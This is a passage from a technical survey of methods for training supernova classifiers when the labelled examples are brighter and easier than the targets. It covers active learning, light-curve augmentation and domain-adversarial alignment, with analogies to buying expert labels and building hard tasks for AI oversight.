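| Random, to magnitude 24.5 | 302 | 73% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Random, to magnitude 25 | 165 | 72% | 65% | 0.305 |

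The deepest plan spent about two and a half hours on each supernova, 15 times as long as the brightest-first plan, and did far better with a fifteenth of the labels. Type Ia supernovae made up 24% of its sample, the same share as in the whole data set, but 54% of the brightest-first sample. When each plan was scored only on its own labelled objects, the brightest-first plan got 0.840 and the deepest 0.494, so astronomers who relied on those scores would have chosen the worse one.

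Labelling fainter objects does not always help. For recognising Type II-P, a common kind of Type II, the plan that stopped at magnitude 24.5 scored 0.586, while the one that went to 25 scored 0.532. Limiting the sample by distance instead of brightness also worked poorly. With the nearer of two distance limits, 90% of the program's Type Ia classifications were correct, but it found only 9% of the real Type Ia objects.

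### Uncertainty sampling

Those plans fix a rule in advance and then pick at random. In active learning, the current model determines which object to label next. Ishida, Beck and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing spectroscopic follow-up strategies for supernova photometric classification with active learning*, used the most common version, uncertainty sampling:

1. Train a random forest of 1,000 decision trees on the labelled supernovae.
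2. Run it on every unlabelled supernova that is available for a spectrum. The share of trees that vote for Type Ia is the estimated probability $p_{\text{Ia}}$.
3. Select the supernova whose probability is closest to one half:
$$x^* = \arg\min_x \left|\,p_{\text{Ia}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$
4. Take its spectrum, and add the supernova and its type to the labelled set.
5. Retrain the forest and repeat until the telescope time runs out.

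If 990 of the trees vote for Type Ia, a spectrum will probably confirm the vote and change little, but if 500 do, the spectrum will shift the boundary between the classes whichever type it shows.

Ishida and colleagues began with the biased confirmed set from the reissued challenge data, about 1,100 supernovae, and added 1,000 labels one at a time under three policies. The first imitated usual practice by drawing from the unlabelled supernovae most similar to the confirmed ones. The second drew at random from the whole pool, and the third used uncertainty sampling. On a separate group of unconfirmed supernovae, the figure of merit stayed near 0.15 under usual practice but rose to 0.32 with random choice and 0.39 with uncertainty sampling.

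Nearly doubling the labelled set barely helped when the new labels were like the old ones. Replacing the usual targets with randomly chosen objects produced 0.17 of the 0.24 improvement, and uncertainty sampling added the other 0.07. Under the usual practice, the forest found 92% of the Type Ia supernovae (its efficiency), but only 36% of the objects it classified as Type Ia were Type Ia (its purity). The other policies gave it more examples of the other types, which raised purity to over 70% but lowered efficiency to 63% with random choice and about 72% with uncertainty sampling.

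This first test was unrealistic because the program could request a spectrum of any supernova, including ones too faint for any telescope or already gone.

### Choosing while the supernova is still visible

A supernova is easiest to identify near its peak, which lasts a few days, so astronomers must choose their targets before they have the full light curve. Ishida and colleagues simulated this over 180 days. Each day the program used only the brightness measurements made so far, and it could request labels only for supernovae then at magnitude 24 or brighter in the r filter, which the researchers took as the limit for an 8-metre telescope.

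The simulation started from either the biased confirmed set or almost no labels, and allowed either one or five spectra a night. The table gives the final results for active learning.

| Starting labels | Spectra per night | Purity | Efficiency | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased confirmed set | 1 | 55% | 78% | 0.23 |
| One random supernova | 1 | about 80% | 27% | 0.14 |
| Biased confirmed set | 5 | 69% | 69% | 0.31 |
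| Five random supernovae | 5 | 76% | 44% | 0.22 |

Starting without the biased set gave higher purity and lower efficiency. Type Ia supernovae are over-represented in the biased set, so a forest trained on it applies that label too often. It finds most of the real Type Ia supernovae along with many false ones, and 160 new labels are too few to outweigh the 1,100 old ones. A forest that starts from a single supernova doesn't have this bias, but it has only 161 training examples by the end. It labels a supernova Type Ia only when the light curve is close to one of the few Type Ia examples it was trained on, so it is usually right but misses most of the other Type Ia supernovae.

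Ishida and colleagues recommend that a new survey build its own training set from its first nights, because false positives do the most harm in cosmology. Their results support this only if purity matters above all. The figure of merit, which already penalises each false positive threefold, was higher with the old labels at both observing rates.

The simulation also shows that the labelled set need not match the target set. Because of the magnitude limit, the queried supernovae resembled the unconfirmed ones only slightly more than the original confirmed set did, yet they improved the classification considerably. The 800 spectra from the run with five queries a night would have needed almost exactly the same exposure time as the original confirmed set.

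### Limited telescope time

The RESSPECT project is developing a system to recommend targets for the Rubin Observatory's survey. *Active learning with RESSPECT* (Kennamer, de Souza and colleagues, 2020) accounted for the telescope time each spectrum would take. It simulated two telescopes, with 4-metre and 8-metre mirrors, each available for six hours a night. The exposure time a supernova needed depended on the telescope and on the supernova's brightness that night, and no supernova could take more than two hours.

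This budget allowed about 1,800 labels over the survey. When training started from the biased confirmed set, choosing randomly among the observable supernovae gave a figure of merit of 0.31, and the best active-learning rule gave 0.35. When it started from ten supernovae, random choice gave 0.27 and the best rule gave 0.34. For comparison, a run that started from 1,000 randomly drawn supernovae and kept adding random ones reached 0.37.

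Choosing objects carefully therefore mattered less when the starting set was large and biased. But starting from the small set gave nearly the same final score with 1,093 fewer labels. More elaborate rules, meant to avoid picking similar supernovae on the same night, did not clearly beat simple uncertainty sampling. Ranking candidates with regard to how much of the labelling budget each would use changed almost nothing. The simulation left out bad weather, failed observations and wrong labels.

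### A survey with a fixed brightness limit

TiDES, the 4MOST programme, will do little selection because it will target every live supernova within its brightness limit. In *Optimising a magnitude-limited spectroscopic training sample for photometric classification of supernovae*, Carrick, Hook and colleagues simulated how well such a sample would train a classifier. From the reissued challenge data, they drew training sets of about 500 supernovae that followed 4MOST's expected success rate, which falls to 50% at magnitude 22.25. Across four learning algorithms, the average AUC ranged from 0.55 (barely better than guesswork) to 0.70. Matching the share of Type Ia to that of the target set made no noticeable difference, so the missing faint supernovae caused the poor results.

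They then added about 1,000 faint supernovae, which would take 1,000 hours on the Very Large Telescope and 100 hours on the future Extremely Large Telescope. The average AUCs rose to between 0.95 and 0.97, as good as with a random training set. This also tripled the number of labels, but Ishida and colleagues' experiment suggests that 1,000 more bright supernovae would not have helped much.

The real proportions will be less favourable. TiDES expects to collect over 30,000 spectra, so 1,000 faint supernovae would make up about 3% of the training set, compared with two thirds in the simulation. Carrick and colleagues also doubt that the larger telescopes will observe more than a few hundred live supernovae. They suggest using active learning to choose which objects to observe just beyond 4MOST's limit.

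### Active learning on a live survey

*Real-Time Active Learning for optimised spectroscopic follow-up* (Möller, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes the first use of active learning to direct a telescope in real time, between September 2023 and August 2024. The team used Fink, a service that sorts survey alerts within minutes, to recognise Type Ia supernovae early in alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey in California. They started with 30 labelled light curves. Each night the program picked the ten candidates whose estimated probability of being Type Ia was closest to 0.5 and sent them to the astronomers, who scheduled some for observation on a 2.3-metre telescope in Australia.

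The resulting 92 spectra improved the classifier as much as 127 or more spectra from the follow-up programmes other teams were running at the same time. This cut observing time by about a quarter, or one and a half nights out of just over five.

The campaign did not test whether this works for faint supernovae. Its candidates had a median magnitude of 19.5, about the same as the other programmes' targets. Möller and colleagues also measured performance on 2,340 supernovae whose types were already known, mostly from other teams' spectra. The result shows that a model can choose well among objects bright enough to observe.

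A further problem was that 68 of the 178 candidates were never classified. For most of these, bad weather or other observing priorities delayed the spectrum until the object had faded, and for a few the spectrum was too noisy. The unclassified candidates were mostly faint or quick to fade, so some of the original selection bias returned even though those objects had been chosen for labelling.

Labelling will be harder at the Rubin Observatory. Astronomers will have to choose targets before the light curves are informative, and the effort needed to obtain a label will vary greatly with brightness and position in the sky, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026). The paper also expresses more caution than Ishida and colleagues about starting with no labels, because an unrepresentative first sample can distort every later choice. Möller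 and colleagues are building a network that passes Fink's candidates to robotic telescopes and processes the data automatically, which would shorten the wait for a label.

### Labels from people

Richards, Starr and colleagues relied on human judgment rather than the spectra used in supernova experiments, which makes their work a closer parallel to AI oversight. They studied variable stars, whose brightness rises and falls, often in regular cycles. They first ran a controlled test on 1,542 stars of known class. The half they used as labelled data contained too few stars with short cycles and small changes in brightness. Adding 100 well-chosen labels reduced the error rate on the remaining stars from 29.1% to 25.5%. Weighting the classes reduced it by only 0.4 points, and adding the model's own most confident predictions to the training set increased it. Their selection rules favoured stars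 that resembled many unlabelled stars and few labelled ones, since choosing stars only by the model's uncertainty can waste labels on unusual cases.

They then applied the method to a survey of 50,124 variable stars. Eleven people examined 615 of them, using the light curves and other catalogues. Several people saw each star, and the system counted only the votes of those who had usually agreed with the majority. It accepted a label only if at least 70% of the people who looked at the star gave one, which left 415 labelled stars.

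These labels raised the classifier's agreement with an existing catalogue from 65.5% to 79.5%. The number of stars it assigned to one rare class fell from 9,109 to 442. Agreement is an imperfect measure here because the catalogue's labels came partly from an older neural network.

Two details of the procedure matter for AI. To avoid wasting people's time, the researchers multiplied each star's selection score by

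$$1 - C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the estimated probability that people cannot classify the star. This steers the effort away from some of the hardest cases, especially stars without a regular cycle. Counting only the people who agree with the majority has a different weakness. It filters out careless labellers, but if most people make the same mistake, it keeps them and excludes the few who are right.

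### Buying expert labels for AI systems

For an AI system, a query means asking a qualified person to judge a hard case. A developer might pay a mathematician to check a model's solution to a competition problem, or a biologist to say which of two answers about an experiment is better. The supernova results suggest that even a few hundred such labels could help more than thousands of extra easy ones, although a language model may need them less if it already generalizes well from easy problems.

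The cheap labels in the supernova experiments were accurate, and their only fault was that they described bright objects. AI developers can also buy cheap labels for the hard cases, from people less qualified to judge them. Whether these labels are worth buying depends on what kinds of mistakes the labellers make.

Suppose that a developer wants to know how often a model's answers to some kind of question are correct. If the true rate is close to 50% and labellers make random errors at a known rate $\eta$, then $n$ labels carry as much information as

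$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,(1 - 2\eta)^2$$

perfect ones. A generalist who is wrong 20% of the time provides labels worth 0.36 of a perfect one, and a specialist who is wrong 5% of the time provides labels worth 0.81. One specialist label is therefore worth 2.25 generalist labels. If it costs ten times as much, the generalists are the better buy.

This calculation fails when the errors are not random. If every generalist accepts the same plausible but false argument, adding more generalists will not correct the error. Shared errors are a serious risk on hard questions, and a few specialist labels can reveal them when many cheap generalist labels cannot. It might be sensible to buy generalist labels for most questions and specialist labels for a sample of those same questions, to find out where the generalists make the same mistake.

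### Choosing which preferences to collect

Uncertainty sampling carries over directly to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. A reward model gives answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the usual formula turns these into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The most uncertain pairs are those with nearly equal scores. Asking people about such pairs of current answers is the direct alternative to reweighting old comparisons, which is what Ackermann and colleagues do.

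Two answers can get equal scores because the reward model fails to detect which is better, or because they are equally good. In the second case a person's choice between them is nearly random, so paying for that label does little to improve the model. Labelling a supernova from its spectrum rarely has this problem, because a supernova has a definite type.

One of the rules that Kennamer and colleagues tested can separate the two situations. It trains a committee of $N$ models and measures how far their predictions $P_c$ differ from the committee's average $\bar{P}$:

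$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_c(y \mid x)\,\|\,\bar{P}(y \mid x)\right),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If ten reward models all put the probability at 50%, then $D = 0$. If five put it at 90% and five at 10%, the average is still 50%, but $D$ is 0.53 bits. Plain uncertainty sampling treats the two pairs alike, whereas the committee rule selects the second. In the supernova simulations, the committee rule scored slightly below simple uncertainty sampling, by 0.34 to 0.35 and by 0.31 to 0.32. It may be more useful for preferences, where real ties are common.

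### Wrong experts, missing experts and confident errors

The main obstacle to using this remedy in AI is label quality. A faint supernova needs a longer exposure than a bright one, but a long enough exposure produces a spectrum that is nearly as trustworthy. Carrick and colleagues could therefore assume that every successful spectrum gives the correct type. But an expert takes longer to answer a hard question and is still more likely to get it wrong.

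Uncertainty sampling makes this worse, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Suppose a specialist's error rate is 5% on typical questions and 30% on those where the model's confidence is lowest. By the formula above, the value of each label falls from 0.81 to 0.16, so the developer needs about five times as many labels, even if the errors are random. Some fields offer a better test than an expert's opinion. A computer can check a formal proof, and an experiment can test a prediction, though perhaps only years later.

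No budget can buy a label for a question that no expert is qualified to judge. Astronomers similarly can't label supernovae that are too faint for any telescope. In Ishida and colleagues' simulation, the program could not request a label for a supernova while it was fainter than magnitude 24, but labels for supernovae just brighter than this improved the overall results. Experts could likewise label the hardest questions they can still judge, though this would help with questions they can't judge only if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

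Uncertainty sampling also misses errors that the model makes with confidence. If some faint Type Ic supernovae have light curves that match only Type Ia supernovae in the labelled set, nearly all the trees will vote for Type Ia and the program will not select them for spectroscopy. Similarly, suppose a reward model is confident about 9,000 of 10,000 answers and wrong about 450 of those. Labelling the 1,000 answers it is least confident about would reveal none of the 450 errors. Checking 200 of the confident judgments at random would reveal about ten, so random audits can also measure a model's error rate.

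## Altering or simulating labelled cases so that they resemble hard ones

Confirming a faint supernova takes hours of telescope time, but an astronomer who has already confirmed a bright one can calculate how it would look from farther away. Distance dims light, the expansion of the universe stretches it to longer wavelengths, and a camera's noise follows patterns that astronomers can measure. None of this changes what kind of star exploded, so astronomers can turn one labelled bright supernova into many labelled faint ones without taking more spectra. Making new training examples by altering labelled ones is called augmentation.

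The difficulty is that light curves have gaps. Showing the supernova at another distance requires its brightness at times and wavelengths that nobody measured.

### Filling in a light curve

Astronomers usually fill these gaps with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown curve as random but smooth. It assumes that the brightnesses on any set of nights follow a joint normal distribution, and that brightnesses on nearby nights are strongly correlated. Revsbech, Trotta and van Dyk (2017), in *STACCATO*, used a standard formula for the covariance between nights $t$ and $s$:

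$$K(t,s) = \tau^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-s)^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets how far the curve typically swings and $l$ sets how many days it takes the correlation to fade. Fitting means finding values of $\tau$ and $l$ that suit the measurements. The estimated brightness $m$ on a new night, and its variance $v$, are then

$$m = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\mathbf{\Sigma})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v = \tau^2 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\mathbf{\Sigma})^{-1}\mathbf{k},$$

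where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the measurements, $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ contains their squared errors, $\mathbf{K}$ the covariances between measured nights, and $\mathbf{k}$ the covariances between those nights and the new one.

Suppose a single measurement is 10 units with an error of 1, $\tau$ is 10 units and $l$ is 10 days. The estimate is 9.9 ± 1.4 one day after the measurement and 6.0 ± 8.0 ten days after it. Many curves fit such data, and drawing one at random from the joint distribution gives a synthetic light curve. Curves drawn this way are close together near a measurement and spread apart in the gaps between measurements.

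### STACCATO

Revsbech and colleagues used such draws to enlarge the training set from the original 2010 challenge. They estimated each supernova's propensity score from its redshift and brightness, then divided the supernovae by score into five equal groups, as StratLearn later did. The three groups least likely to receive spectra contained only 17, 6 and 2 confirmed supernovae. They drew up to ten synthetic curves for each of these supernovae and added confirmed ones from neighbouring groups so that they could train a separate classifier for each group. The table shows the AUC on unconfirmed supernovae.

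| Group | Confirmed supernovae | Ordinary training | Grouping only | Grouping and synthetic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most likely to be confirmed) | 947 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 245 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.926 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.791 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.842 |

Across all groups, the AUC rose from 0.919 to 0.961, compared with 0.977 for a random training set. However, the researchers had used the true types of some unconfirmed supernovae to decide how many curves to draw.

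The synthetic curves account for most of the gain only in the faintest group. In groups 3 and 4, the grouping contributed more to the gain. StratLearn later reached 0.977 on the 2010 data without synthetic curves, though its classifier also used redshift and brightness as inputs. Revsbech and colleagues report a 50-fold increase in the share of real Type Ia among the group 5 objects ranked most likely to be Type Ia, but this compares the top 20 under their method with the top 200 under ordinary training.

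STACCATO also leaves every supernova at its original distance. It can generate any number of light curves from the two confirmed supernovae in group 5, but all are versions of the same two explosions, neither of which is a Type Ia.

### Moving supernovae to greater distances

Boone (2019), in *Avocado*, took the further step of turning near supernovae into distant ones:

1. Fit a Gaussian process in both time and wavelength, so that a measurement through one filter also informs the curve in the others.
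2. Choose a new redshift, usually a higher one. Stretch the curve in time, and read off the brightness at the wavelengths that would now fall in each filter.
3. Dim the supernova to match its new distance.
4. Delete observations, including a block of 250 days to imitate the part of the year when the telescope cannot see that patch of sky.
5. Add noise typical of the target set, and discard the result if the telescope would not have detected it.

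Boone's rules allow a supernova observed at redshift 0.18 to be simulated at redshifts up to 0.77. At 0.77, it appears about 30 times fainter and its light curve lasts 1.5 times as long. Its simulated brightness through a filter at 750 nanometres is based on light originally observed at 500 nanometres. Boone used the Gaussian process's best estimate instead of random draws and added its uncertainty to the error bars, reasoning that the uncertainty reflects poor measurement rather than real variety among supernovae.

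Boone developed the method for PLAsTiCC, a public competition in late 2018 that attracted 1,094 teams. The organisers simulated about 3.5 million objects as LSST would observe them, including supernovae, variable stars and active galaxies. They revealed the types of only 7,846, or 0.2%. The median redshift was 0.18 for these labelled objects and 0.43 for the full set.

An early version of Boone's program won the challenge. According to *Models and Simulations for the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time Series Classification Challenge* (2019), augmentation had enlarged its training set from 8,000 to 270,000 objects. The published version used 591,410 and reached an AUC of 0.957 for Type Ia, against 0.934 for the next best single entry. It improved on the winning version mainly because Boone limited how far the program could move a supernova and carried the light curve's uncertainty into the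 error bars. The earlier version had moved some objects so far that their light curves depended on guesses about unmeasured ultraviolet light.

The competition can't show how much of the win was due to augmentation, because the entries differed in many other ways. Other leading teams also degraded their training data by enlarging error bars or removing observations, according to *Results of the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (2020). Better evidence came just after the contest, when participants trained different algorithms on the augmented set and beat the winning score.

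Augmentation does not supply the right proportions of each type at each distance. Astronomers know the rates of supernovae beyond redshift 1 only to within about 50%, so Boone trained a second version of the classifier with weights that gave every class the same spread of redshifts. With the threshold set for 95% purity, the unweighted version found 80% of the Type Ia supernovae around redshift 0.8 but fewer than 40% of the nearby ones, because few nearby objects in its training set were Type Ia. The weighted version found about 70% of the nearby ones.

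### Synthetic faint supernovae compared with real ones

*Optimising a magnitude-limited spectroscopic training sample for photometric classification of supernovae* uses 4MOST simulations to isolate the effect of Boone's method. The researchers tried adding the faint supernovae that would take 1,100 hours to confirm, and also tried making up to 50 altered copies of each bright one. They ran each training set through four algorithms, ten times each.

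| Training set | Average AUC across the four algorithms | Runs reaching 95% purity, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bright only | 0.547–0.702 | 10 |
| Bright, augmented | 0.942–0.965 | 16 |
| Bright and faint | 0.946–0.969 | 30 |
| Bright and faint, all augmented | 0.980–0.985 | 33 |

The altered copies gave nearly as high an AUC as the 1,100 hours of observing, but they were much less reliable for assembling the pure sample that cosmologists need. Augmenting the faint supernovae as well gave the best results, because the Gaussian process could then work from real measurements of distant objects.

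This test favours augmentation, however, because the data were simulated. Dobryakov, Malanchev and colleagues point out in *Photometric Data-driven Classification of Type Ia Supernovae in the Open Supernova Catalog* (2020) that the challenge data sets reproduce a few well-observed historical supernovae at different distances, so Boone's method repeats much of the process that created the faint test objects. Real distant supernovae may differ from near ones in ways that the simulation omits.

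### A test on real supernovae

Townsend, Nordin and colleagues (2026), in *Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility*, tested augmentation on about 9,500 real supernovae whose types were known from spectra. They trained on the brightest 90% of each class and tested on the faintest 10%.

Their augmentation was simpler than Boone's. They measured how the survey's errors grow as objects get fainter, then raised each supernova's redshift by up to 0.1, dimmed it, and added noise to match its new brightness. They corrected for the shift in wavelength using standard spectra for each type. They didn't fit a Gaussian process or adjust the timing, because redshift changes this small stretch a light curve by less than about 10%. In the version they selected, they made ten copies of each Type Ia and more copies of the rarer types. A neural network summarised each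 light curve in a few numbers, and a set of decision trees used those numbers to predict the type.

The table gives the share of real Type Ia supernovae that the program found. The second test set contains copies of the faint supernovae with even more noise.

| Training set | Faint supernovae | Faint supernovae with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 90% | 86% |
| Bright, augmented | 95% | 96% |

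Augmentation halved the number of missed Type Ia supernovae in the real faint set. In the noisier set, 99% of the objects that the program trained with augmentation classified as Type Ia were Type Ia. These figures are probably a little too favourable, because Townsend and colleagues chose the augmentation settings using results on the same two test sets. The program also found 96% of 320 Type Ia supernovae from another catalogue, but this test included no other types, so it could not reveal false positives. The program's overall accuracy of about 95% comes from random splits of the data, in which the training and test supernovae were equally bright before augmentation.

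In a live trial between July and November 2024, an earlier version of the program predicted the types of supernovae before their spectra were taken, and was right for 78% of them. It found 17 of the 19 Type Ia supernovae and wrongly gave that label to four others. It had a median of only nine detections per object, and several errors came from wrong redshifts in galaxy catalogues. The trial was small, but it reflects ordinary working conditions better than the catalogue tests.

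All the labelled test supernovae were still bright enough for someone to have taken a spectrum. The results show that augmentation helps at the faint end of the labelled range, and they give some reason to expect that it also helps with supernovae slightly fainter than those.

### Training only on simulations

Astronomers can also simulate the whole training set, which gives them as many faint examples as they want, each with a label known to be correct. The Dark Energy Survey trained the classifier behind its cosmological results this way. However, a program trained on simulations may learn features that real supernovae lack.

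Dobryakov and colleagues measured this effect in both directions. They trained one random forest on 1,527 real objects from a public catalogue and another on PLAsTiCC simulations with the same proportion of Type Ia supernovae, then tested each on both kinds of data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on simulations | Tested on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 0.833 | 0.761 |
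| Real data | 0.702 | 0.876 |

The program trained on simulations scored 0.115 below the one trained on real objects when both were tested on real data, and 0.131 above it when both were tested on simulations. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the simulation-trained program, whose score fell from 0.843 on simulations to 0.739 on real data.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a modern survey. The real light curves came from many telescopes, and the researchers used only one filter, which removed information about colour. They suggest that simulations might transfer better to data from a single survey. Gaussian processes did not improve their results, but the researchers used them only to smooth the existing light curves and not to make fainter copies, so this finding does not count against Boone's method.

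Augmentation relies less on simulation, because the explosion and any peculiarities it has are real, and only the distance and observing conditions are artificial.

### What the method assumes

Let $T$ be the alteration, such as moving a supernova to redshift 0.77. Augmentation works if

$$y(T(x)) = y(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_S(T(x) \mid y) \approx p_T(x \mid y).$$

Altering labelled cases to resemble hard ones requires that each label stays correct after the change, and that the altered cases of each class look like the real hard cases of that class. Supernovae easily meet the first condition, since a Type Ia remains a Type Ia at any distance, even when its light curve is too noisy for anyone to recognise it.

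The second condition is easier to violate. When Townsend and colleagues randomly shifted the observation times by as little as 0.1 days, the purity of their Type Ia sample fell, probably because the shifts distorted the colours, which depend on comparing filters at the same moment. The altered light curves still had the correct type labels but were no longer realistic.

Augmentation also cannot produce kinds of supernova that are missing from the labelled set. PLAsTiCC included about 13,000 objects of four kinds for which the organisers had released no labelled examples. Boone knows of no entrant who identified them. The top five teams, including Boone, assigned them probabilities by formula, and Boone tuned his formula by submitting guesses and watching the score. Townsend and colleagues left rare subtypes out of training, and their program then classified 48% of the peculiar Type Ia supernovae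 and 62% of the peculiar Types Ib and Ic as ordinary Type Ia.

The properties of a known type can also change with distance. Type Ia supernovae vary with the galaxies they occur in, and distant galaxies, seen as they were billions of years ago, differ from nearby ones. Boone therefore recommends taking spectra of many well-observed supernovae at intermediate distances, which need less alteration to resemble distant ones. This would use less telescope time than a representative sample, though the 4MOST simulations suggest that some truly faint supernovae are still worth including.

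### Making hard tasks for AI

Faintness is the main reason some supernovae are hard to classify, and we know from physics how it alters a light curve. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a question hard. But AI developers can make a task harder in particular ways while keeping track of the right answer.

A developer can make a hard problem by joining easy ones, such as a chain of 20 arithmetic problems in which each answer is a quantity in the next problem. If a model solves each step 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get the whole chain right only 67% of the time. The label remains trustworthy because a computer can work out the final answer from the known answers to the parts. This requires the parts to combine by an exact rule, so it doesn't work for a written argument, which can be unsound even if each of its paragraphs is sound.

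These chains resemble long routine work, such as bookkeeping, where the main risk is making a mistake along the way. They are less like a competition problem where the hard part is finding the first step, because the developer has already divided the task into steps. Sun and colleagues' division of the MATH problems would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one model on chains of problems from levels 1 to 3 and another on the same problems unchained, then compare them on levels 4 and 5.

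**Hiding information from the grader.** Someone who has read a long report can write questions about it and record the answers. A judge who has not seen the report must then decide which of two AI answers is correct. The label remains trustworthy because the person who recorded it had the full text. The closest parallel in astronomy is deleting observations from a well-measured light curve.

Hiding information from the judge imitates an overseer who lacks time or access, such as a manager approving changes to a large program without reading all of it. It is a poorer imitation of an overseer who lacks expertise. A quotation from the hidden text may settle the matter for a judge who lacks only time or access, but someone who does not know the mathematics may be unable to follow a proof even if they see all of it. Hiding information also makes the task harder only for the judge, so it is better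 suited to testing methods of oversight than to producing hard problems for a model to learn from.

A developer can plant an error in hard work by changing one step of an expert's proof or a working program, then ask a model or a person to find it. The change supplies the label, which is correct as long as the change breaks something. In a program, a failing test can confirm that. The "no error" labels on unaltered copies are less certain, because hard work often contains errors that nobody has noticed.

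Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. Planted errors are usually confined to one place, while a natural error may follow from a misunderstanding that the author and the reviewers share. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and find 40 natural ones. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, the work contained 50 of them and 10 remain. If they catch only 40% of natural errors, it contained 100 and 60 remain. A model trained on planted errors might also learn to spot signs of editing, such as a step that doesn't match the style of the steps around it, which would not help it find natural errors.

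Some problems are much easier to create than to solve, so a hard problem with a known answer can be made by working backwards from the solution. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can be extremely slow. Differentiating a formula is routine and yields an integration problem whose answer is already known. The labels are as reliable as the calculation, and the problems can be far harder than any person could solve unaided. Where a problem has several right answers, a computer can often check a proposed one directly, for instance by differentiating a proposed integral.

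The construction method determines which problems appear. Differentiating random formulas tends to produce long integrals with comparatively short answers, while an integral from physics may be short and have a long answer or no simple one. A model can become very good at the first kind without improving much on the second. Working backwards also requires an operation that is easy in one direction and gives a trustworthy result. Mathematics and programming have many such operations, but judging whether a research plan is promising or a policy is wise has none.

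## Learning features that look the same for easy and hard cases

Augmentation requires someone to know how hard cases differ from easy ones, and often nobody does. But both astronomy and AI have plenty of real hard cases without labels, and feature alignment uses these to decide which features a model may rely on. If it's impossible to tell from a model's features whether a case came from the source set (easy and labelled) or the target set (hard and unlabelled), the model cannot be relying on anything peculiar to the source set, so what it learns there should also hold for the target set.

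Importance weights keep the features unchanged and adjust how much each labelled case counts. *A General Approach to Domain Adaptation with Applications in Astronomy* (Vilalta, Dhar Gupta and colleagues, 2018) explains that alignment methods instead transform the easy and hard cases into a new feature space in which the covariate shift assumption is supposed to hold.

### Training against a discriminator

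The best-known method is domain-adversarial training, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) set out. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, a label predictor estimates the label from $z$, and a domain discriminator estimates from $z$ whether the case came from the source or the target set. Each round of training works as follows:

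1. Take a batch of labelled source cases and a batch of unlabelled target cases, and compute the features of both.
2. Predict the labels of the source cases and compute the loss $L_y$.
3. Predict which set every case came from and compute the loss $L_d$. This needs no class labels, because the developer knows which set each case belongs to.
4. Adjust the label predictor to reduce $L_y$ and the discriminator to reduce $L_d$.
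5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce $L_y - \gamma L_d$, so that its features help the label predictor and hinder the discriminator.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator performs the last step. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\gamma$ on the way back, so the extractor's updates make the two sets harder to tell apart instead of easier. With $\gamma = 0$, the extractor trains as it would without the discriminator. If $\gamma$ is too large, the features may lose information that the label predictor needs. If every input had the same features, for example, no discriminator could separate the two sets, but the features would be useless for predicting labels.

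A related method replaces the discriminator with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that measures the distance between the two sets' average features, and adds that distance to the loss.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The theoretical case for alignment comes from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2007 and 2010. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

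$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) + \lambda^*,$$

where $h$ is the trained classifier and $\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of classifiers it was chosen from.

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate on the target set.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the source set.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree on the source set with how often they disagree on the target set. This term is the largest difference that any pair produces, and estimating it requires no labels.
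- $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total that any single classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve when its error rates on the two sets are added together.

The proof is short. On the target set, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on the source set, and on the source set they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Therefore

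$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h),$$

and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda^*$. If the source error is 5%, the difference term 10% and $\lambda^*$ 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

Training on the source labels reduces $\varepsilon_S(h)$, and alignment reduces the difference term. But nobody can calculate $\lambda^*$ without target labels, and alignment can increase it, because changing the features changes what the best classifier can achieve.

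### Galaxy images and redshifts

In *DeepMerge II*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise merging galaxies. In one test, the source set was clean simulated images of about 15,400 distant galaxies, and the target set was images of the same galaxies with added noise. In a harder test, the source set was simulated images of nearby galaxies and the target set real photographs from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller of their two networks.

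| Target set | Training | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | Ordinary | 85% | 58% |
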